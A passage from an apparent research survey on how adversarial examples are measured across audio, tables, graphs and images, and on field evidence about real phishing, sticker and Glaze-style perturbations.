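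*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a more recent test with expert listeners. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment tried to tell attacked recordings from clean ones in 12 pairs. On average they did not do significantly better than chance, although, according to the paper, a less conservative statistical test might have found a difference.

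An audio attack can change the speaker's voice as well as the noise and wording. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), listeners rated sound quality, wording and the speaker's voice separately. One rival attack averaged 3.32 for wording but only 1.66 for voice, on what is normally a five-point scale, so a transcription test alone would have missed its worst fault.

### Audio-quality scores and listeners

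PESQ, a standard score for telephone speech, aligns an altered recording with its original, converts both into a rough model of what people hear, and predicts a rating from the differences. UTMOS is a neural network that predicts a rating from the altered recording alone.

In *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), 14 people rated 80 recordings, including originals, recordings with random noise, and recordings altered to lower the UTMOS score without sounding worse. PESQ had a linear correlation of 0.90 with the ratings of individual recordings and 0.96 with the average ratings for the eight types of recording. UTMOS had a correlation of only about 0.68 with the same eight averages. One set of altered recordings received a rating of 3.50 from listeners but a UTMOS score of 2.01.

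UTMOS scores also erred in the opposite direction, staying high for badly damaged speech, though Huang and Toda established the damage with PESQ and their own listening, not in the listening test. PESQ had an advantage in this comparison because the attacks targeted UTMOS. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) describes a speech-enhancement system that was trained to maximise PESQ and scored well on it, but listeners rated it very poorly.

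PESQ also did well on non-adversarial recordings damaged by neural compression, with a correlation of about 0.90 in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025). NISQA, a learned score, did poorly on those recordings. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) used NISQA as its computed measure of quality for adversarial speech, so its NISQA results should be read with caution, although compression damage and adversarial noise may sound quite different.

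Scores for music look much weaker. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) asked 200 volunteers to compare original music clips with altered ones. The rank correlations between existing scores and listeners' judgements ranged from 0.18 for SNR to 0.44 for the best learned score. A model the researchers trained for this task reached 0.65. Some alterations changed the pitch or speed, which misaligns the two waveforms and ruins the SNR even when the music still sounds similar. The researchers simulated all the alterations, so the result doesn't show how well these scores work on noise from an actual attack.

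### Small changes that make a table impossible

Each pixel in an image has the same unit, but a loan application may list income in dollars, age in years and state of residence. A distance computed from the raw numbers would treat one year of age like one dollar of income. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the result depends on each column's smallest and largest values, so one very high income makes all the other incomes look alike.

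Columns also have to agree with one another. In a loan dataset used in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers only the instalment field, by $10, the rescaled change is just 0.007 when instalments range from $0 to $1,500. But a loan on those terms can't have an instalment of $322.14, and software could reject the form after one calculation. The attacker could fix this by also lowering the loan amount to about $9,699. If loans run up to $40,000, the total L2 distance is then 0.010, so the corrected application is farther from the original than the one software could reject.

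Categories cause a similar problem. Many models represent the state of residence as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the applicant's state. An attack that treats these as ordinary numbers can produce a row with 0.6 for Ohio and 0.4 for Texas, which doesn't correspond to any valid entry.

### Who would notice a changed application

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that a loan officer checks some fields more carefully than others. Someone who lies about income runs a bigger risk than someone who lies about the number of pets. Their measure therefore multiplies the change in each column, r, by that column's importance, v:

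perceptibility = ‖r ⊙ v‖₂

On a German credit dataset, the LowProFool attack changed records more than DeepFool did by ordinary distance (0.344 against 0.210), but less by weighted distance (0.039 against 0.076), which multiplies the change in each column by that column's weight. LowProFool succeeded 94% of the time and DeepFool 100%.

These results show that the attack can avoid important columns, but not that an expert would miss the changes. The weights come from each column's correlation with the outcome, and no loan officer looked at the records. The researchers also judged the attack by the measure it minimises. Five years later, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) still found that nobody had compared such measures with human judgement. *TabAttackBench* (2025) adds measures such as the number of changed columns and how unusual the new record is, but these are also computed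 rather than based on human judgement.

Ballet and colleagues kept each column within its observed range but did not enforce relations between columns. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), from the group that built TabularBench, tested LowProFool more strictly, counting any record that broke a rule as a failed attack. On loan data, LowProFool reduced the accuracy of the TabTransformer network only from 69.5% to 69.2%, and it did not reduce the accuracy of four other networks.

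TabularBench standardizes this way of counting across more than 200 models and five datasets, which cover loans, phishing, malware, network traffic and intensive care. Its attack recalculates dependent columns at each step, much like the corrected loan amount above, and runs a slower search if that fails. This attack cut TabTransformer's accuracy on the loan data to 7.9%. The network had seemed robust only because the earlier attack failed to find valid records that fooled it.

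Testing without the rules can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is, if invalid records count as successes, or make the model look safer than it is, if a checker rejects those records and the researcher does not try a better attack. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignored the rules and resistance to attacks that followed them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that the extra step needed to follow the rules added little to the total running time. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial data, also treats records that break such rules as unrealistic.

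A record can satisfy every rule and still look suspicious, because the rules cover only what researchers thought to write down. Label validity also works differently for tables, because it can depend on how a record came to change. If a loan applicant lies about having a savings account, the lie doesn't affect whether they will repay, so the correct label stays the same. If they really open an account and deposit money, their chance of repaying may change. The altered record is the same in both cases, so no distance measure can tell them apart.

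### Edited links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links, or edges, between them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, and a model might predict each paper's subject from its content and citations. An attacker can add or remove links, and the budget usually limits the number of these edits, just as an L0 budget limits the number of changed pixels.

Some attacks also have to preserve the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. A statistical test compares the distributions before and after the attack and rejects the edits if they differ too much. This can catch an attacker who gives one obscure paper hundreds of links. But a few edits barely affect the distribution of a large network. Replacing three of a paper's links to chemistry papers with links to biology papers doesn't change how many links it has, and the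 test doesn't check whether it now looks like a biology paper.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) asked how often permitted edits change the correct answer. They used artificial graphs, in which known probabilities determine each node's features and links, so they could calculate the best possible answer before and after the edits.

Suppose links within a group are three times as likely as links between groups, and a node has three links, all to group A. The links favour A by 27 to 1. If the node's own features favour A by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 54 to 1. An attacker allowed five edits can remove all three links and add two to group B. The odds are then 4.5 to 1 in favour of B, ignoring the slight evidence from missing links. A model that still predicts A has resisted the attack, but it fails to use relevant evidence. Gosch and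 colleagues call this over-robustness, and it resembles the digit models that kept classifying a redrawn 9 as a 4.

In one setting, with a budget equal to the node's number of links plus two, they found edits that changed the best answer for 99.4% of the tested nodes. This is a lower bound, since their search could have missed some. The result applies to artificial graphs, and the calculation needs probabilities that nobody knows for most real networks. The calculation also defines the correct answer by the available evidence. Adding fake citations to a chemistry paper doesn't turn it into a biology paper, so for that task one could reasonably say that the label never changed.

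### The same four questions for each kind of data

| Data | Closeness | Noticeability | Unchanged label | Domain rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | L2, L∞, SSIM | Viewers judge images with or without the original | Viewers name the object | Brightness stays in range |
| Text | Edit distance, embedding similarity | Readers say whether someone altered the text | Readers label the new text | Grammar checker |
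| Audio | Decibels, SNR, PESQ | Listeners report noise or pick out the original | Listeners transcribe the speech | Samples stay in range |
| Tables | Rescaled L2, number of changed columns | Experts or fraud software review the record | Experts check whether the real outcome would change | Software checks ranges, categories and formulas |
| Graphs | Number of edited links | Statistical tests on degrees, or expert review | Researchers recalculate the best answer in artificial graphs | Only possible links, such as citations of earlier papers |

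Two rules from the image studies apply to every row. Human studies should include unaltered examples, and an example that fails a required check should count as a failed attempt.

Measures of closeness can't be compared across types of data. There is no way to equate −31 dB in audio with 8/255 in images or five edited links in a graph, and even within audio, SNR and the hearing threshold ranked the same attack's settings differently. Converting every measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them would require someone to choose the weights, which no listening test or table of loan rules can supply. An average would also let a good result on one question make up for failure on another. The impossible loan application was closer to the original than the possible one, so it would get the better score if closeness had enough weight.

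## Observations of real attacks and deployed tools: when visibility matters

The most important quality requirement depends on what someone wants to do with the altered input. Papers on image attacks usually assume that the attacker needs the change to go unnoticed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, but found no convincing example.

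### Who would compare the input with an original

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve:

- Indistinguishable change: nobody can tell the altered input from a given original.
- Same content: the change may be obvious, but the input must still show the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to watch the fight.
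- No suspicion: the input must look real to the people nearby. Someone whom a venue has banned can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
- Required payload: the attacker can build the input from scratch if it does its job, as a spam email must deliver its advertisement.
- No restriction: a thief unlocking a stolen phone in private can show the camera anything.

Only the first kind of attacker has to worry that someone will closely compare the image with the original. Some popular examples of subtle attacks also make little sense in practice. If someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, a bank teller who looks at the picture will reverse the payment. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change can help an attacker deny the attack or repeat it for longer, but they don't think an attack requires one.

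The case for small changes is mainly about testing. Goodfellow argued that a small limit on the change lets researchers keep the original label without asking anyone to check it. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped the solutions would also work elsewhere.

Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues found little sign of that. They attacked the strongest defended MNIST network of the time by changing only background pixels, outside a narrow margin around the digit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. A clear rule didn't guarantee sound tests either, since later work had already shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

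An attacker who can choose any input can also submit unaltered ones until the model makes a mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make this easier. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was better overall than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow partly disagrees, and argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

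### Edits found on phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or card numbers. It has to get past detection software and then fool a person, so it is a good test of whether attackers hide their changes.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied pages that had confused a security company's detector and reports a lack of evidence for adversarial examples of the kind researchers compute. The attackers had used simpler methods. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 of these pages, collected in July 2022, with edits such as blurry logos and added background patterns. The detector missed more than 9,000 pages in one month, so the 100 examples don't show how many phishers make such edits.

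Cost is a plausible reason. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, asking why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detectors. Research has instead focused on benchmarks, which 80% of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 used for their experiments.

A newer and much larger study gives a more mixed picture. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 real phishing pages between July 2021 and July 2023 and ran them through several detectors. They then reviewed 1,000 misses from each of six detectors by hand. The table covers the four that rely on logos:

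| Detector | Visible difference | Visible difference, leaving out outdated logos | Logo similar to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 54.2% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 34.3% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 65.8% | 24.0% |

The visible differences included new colours, added text and missing logos. On one page, the attacker had written "facebook" in capitals. The third column leaves out outdated logos because they are not necessarily attempts to evade a detector. Some of the other differences may also result from careless copying.

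Ji and colleagues suggest that some of the similar-looking logos could contain deliberate subtle changes, but their evidence is weak. They note that most of these logos scored just below the detector's threshold, though any logo the detector misses must score below it. They also cite image-quality scores as a sign of reasonable similarity. For Phishpedia, all 206 logos in this analysis had an SSIM below 0.7, and 205 had a PSNR above 4 dB. A PSNR of 4 dB means a typical change of about 161 brightness levels out of 255, so exceeding it is almost no evidence of similarity. The researchers also had to guess which genuine logo to compare each one with.

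In a separate test, the researchers altered the logos on copies of real login pages and gave the pages lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% of those with subtle computed perturbations, and 53.0% of those with visible edits. The comparison depends on how strong the perturbations were, but it gives phishers little reason to compute perturbations, which is harder than making visible edits.

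### Whether visible edits put victims off

A visible edit could still fail if it made people distrust the page. Yuan and colleagues showed each of 470 people screenshots of 15 web pages and asked whether each page was legitimate. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the real ones. The other half saw pages that had got past a detector, including some of the 100 found in use.

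| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, found in use | 63% |
| Evasive, made by the researchers with typos | 85% |
| Evasive, made by the researchers in three other ways | 50% to 56% |

Both groups wrongly distrusted a similar share of the legitimate pages (14% and 12%), so general suspicion can't explain the higher rate for the evasive pages found in use. But the edits may not explain it either, because the study didn't compare the same pages before and after an edit. The evasive pages imitated only eight brands, while the ordinary ones imitated 15 and came from an older collection.

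In the pages the researchers edited themselves, the size of a change was a poor predictor of whether people objected to it. A new background image alters far more pixels than a few typos, but only three of 89 written explanations for pages with a new background mentioned it, while 69 of 93 explanations for the misspelled pages mentioned the typos. People judged the page by its text and had no original to compare it with.

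These rates also suggest why a phisher might accept a visible edit. A page succeeds only if it passes the detector and then fools the person:

success = share passing the detector × share of people fooled

Unedited phishing pages fooled 49% of participants, and pages edited to evade the detector fooled 37%. If every edited page passes the detector, editing fools more people overall unless more than about 76% of unedited pages would have passed anyway (0.37 / 0.49). This is only a rough guide, because the participants knew the study was about phishing and were probably more alert than usual.

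### Stickers and patches

Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues describe these stickers as "far from subtle". Viewers in *Hide and Seek* spotted digital patches about 90% of the time, even without the original image for comparison.

Drivers may still ignore a sticker on a road sign, since many signs carry stickers or graffiti. Studies that ask people to look for alterations don't measure how often someone would notice a change without suspecting an attack. An attacker also has easier options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and that signs already get knocked over.

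They also collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The images included a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Nobody tried to hide the mismatch, because it was the joke. The examples came from a search of social media posts, where people share successes more readily than failures, so they don't show how often the app made mistakes.

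### Artists who accept a visible cost

Glaze is a free tool that alters digital art to stop others from training an image generator to copy the artist's style. It misleads a model that learns from the picture rather than one that classifies it, but it faces the same trade-off between effectiveness and appearance.

As Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, explain, the tool first makes a copy of the picture in another style, such as Van Gogh's. It then changes the original so that a network responds to it as it would to the copy:

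minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(copy)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ is the network's list of features, and p is the perceptual budget. The second term is the same kind of LPIPS penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists three pairs of original and altered pictures each, and asked whether they would post the altered version on their own website. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, 94.3% were willing, and at 0.05 more than 92% were. At 0.2, where the changes were plainly visible, 32.8% were still willing. According to the artists' ratings, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the tool's success rate at preventing imitation only from 93.3% to 96.1%. The researchers used 0.05 for their main experiments.

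Artists have good reason to care how their work looks and can always see the original, yet many said they would accept some damage. More than 80% already used watermarks or low-resolution copies to protect their work. The survey probably overstates tolerance among artists in general, because it spread through professional networks that were campaigning against AI imitation. The question was also hypothetical, and the image pairs were chosen at random, so most participants were probably not looking at their own work.

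Artists downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times between its release in March 2023 and that June. That shows strong interest, but some people may have downloaded it several times or never used it.

### What known cases leave out

Field studies count only the attacks that someone has found. Ji and colleagues started from web addresses that people and companies had reported, could open fewer than half of them, and limited how many near-identical pages they kept. Their percentages therefore describe misses in that collection, not in phishing as a whole.

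Investigators can also recognise an obvious edit as an attack more easily than a subtle one, which they may record as an ordinary error. This bias towards obvious edits is probably weaker for phishing than for face recognition. People report a phishing page because it asks for their password, whether or not they notice a strange logo. If a face-recognition system lets in the wrong person, there may be nothing to prompt an investigation.

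The lack of evidence for computed attacks should therefore lower our estimate of how common they are, but it can't rule them out. Recent papers that mention this lack of evidence don't necessarily add new observations. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but cites Apruzzese for this.

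### Matching the requirement to the purpose

| Situation | What the altered input needs | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A person has the original | Imperceptibility, or damage the person accepts | Side-by-side comparison |
| A person sees only the altered input | Naturalness | Real and altered items mixed together |
| Nobody looks | The same label or a working payload | Checking the label or running the program |
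| Benchmark | The same label and a clear limit | People label a sample of finished inputs |
| Training data | Correct labels and a resemblance to expected inputs | Attacks left out of training |

People who see the same input may need different things from it. *AdVersarial* (2018) describes how publishers and advertisers could alter adverts to get past ad-blocking software. Readers never see the original advert, so the altered version only has to look normal to them, but the company that paid for it has the original and may object to a change in colours.

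When nobody looks at an input, keeping it close to the original does not in itself help the attacker. Borji adds that even where people sometimes check inputs, an attacker can wait until no one is watching. Automatic checks still matter, since they can reject an impossible loan application.

A benchmark's limit on changes should apply to whatever must stay the same. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which participants could rewrite a phishing page's code to evade a detector as long as the displayed page looked the same. A limit on the number of changed characters would have been just as clear but less relevant, since a victim sees the displayed page and not its code.

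Small pixel budgets remain useful for comparing image models if someone checks the labels. This check is needed because some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer showed their original class even at a budget of 8/255. Borji proposes plotting accuracy against the strength of the change, including visible changes, to show whether a model fails just beyond the usual budget. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing models on types of change that were absent from their training.

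Changes to training examples don't need to be invisible either. Gilmer and colleagues praise an older spam filter designed to withstand deliberately misspelled words. Any reader could see the misspellings, but spammers were using them.
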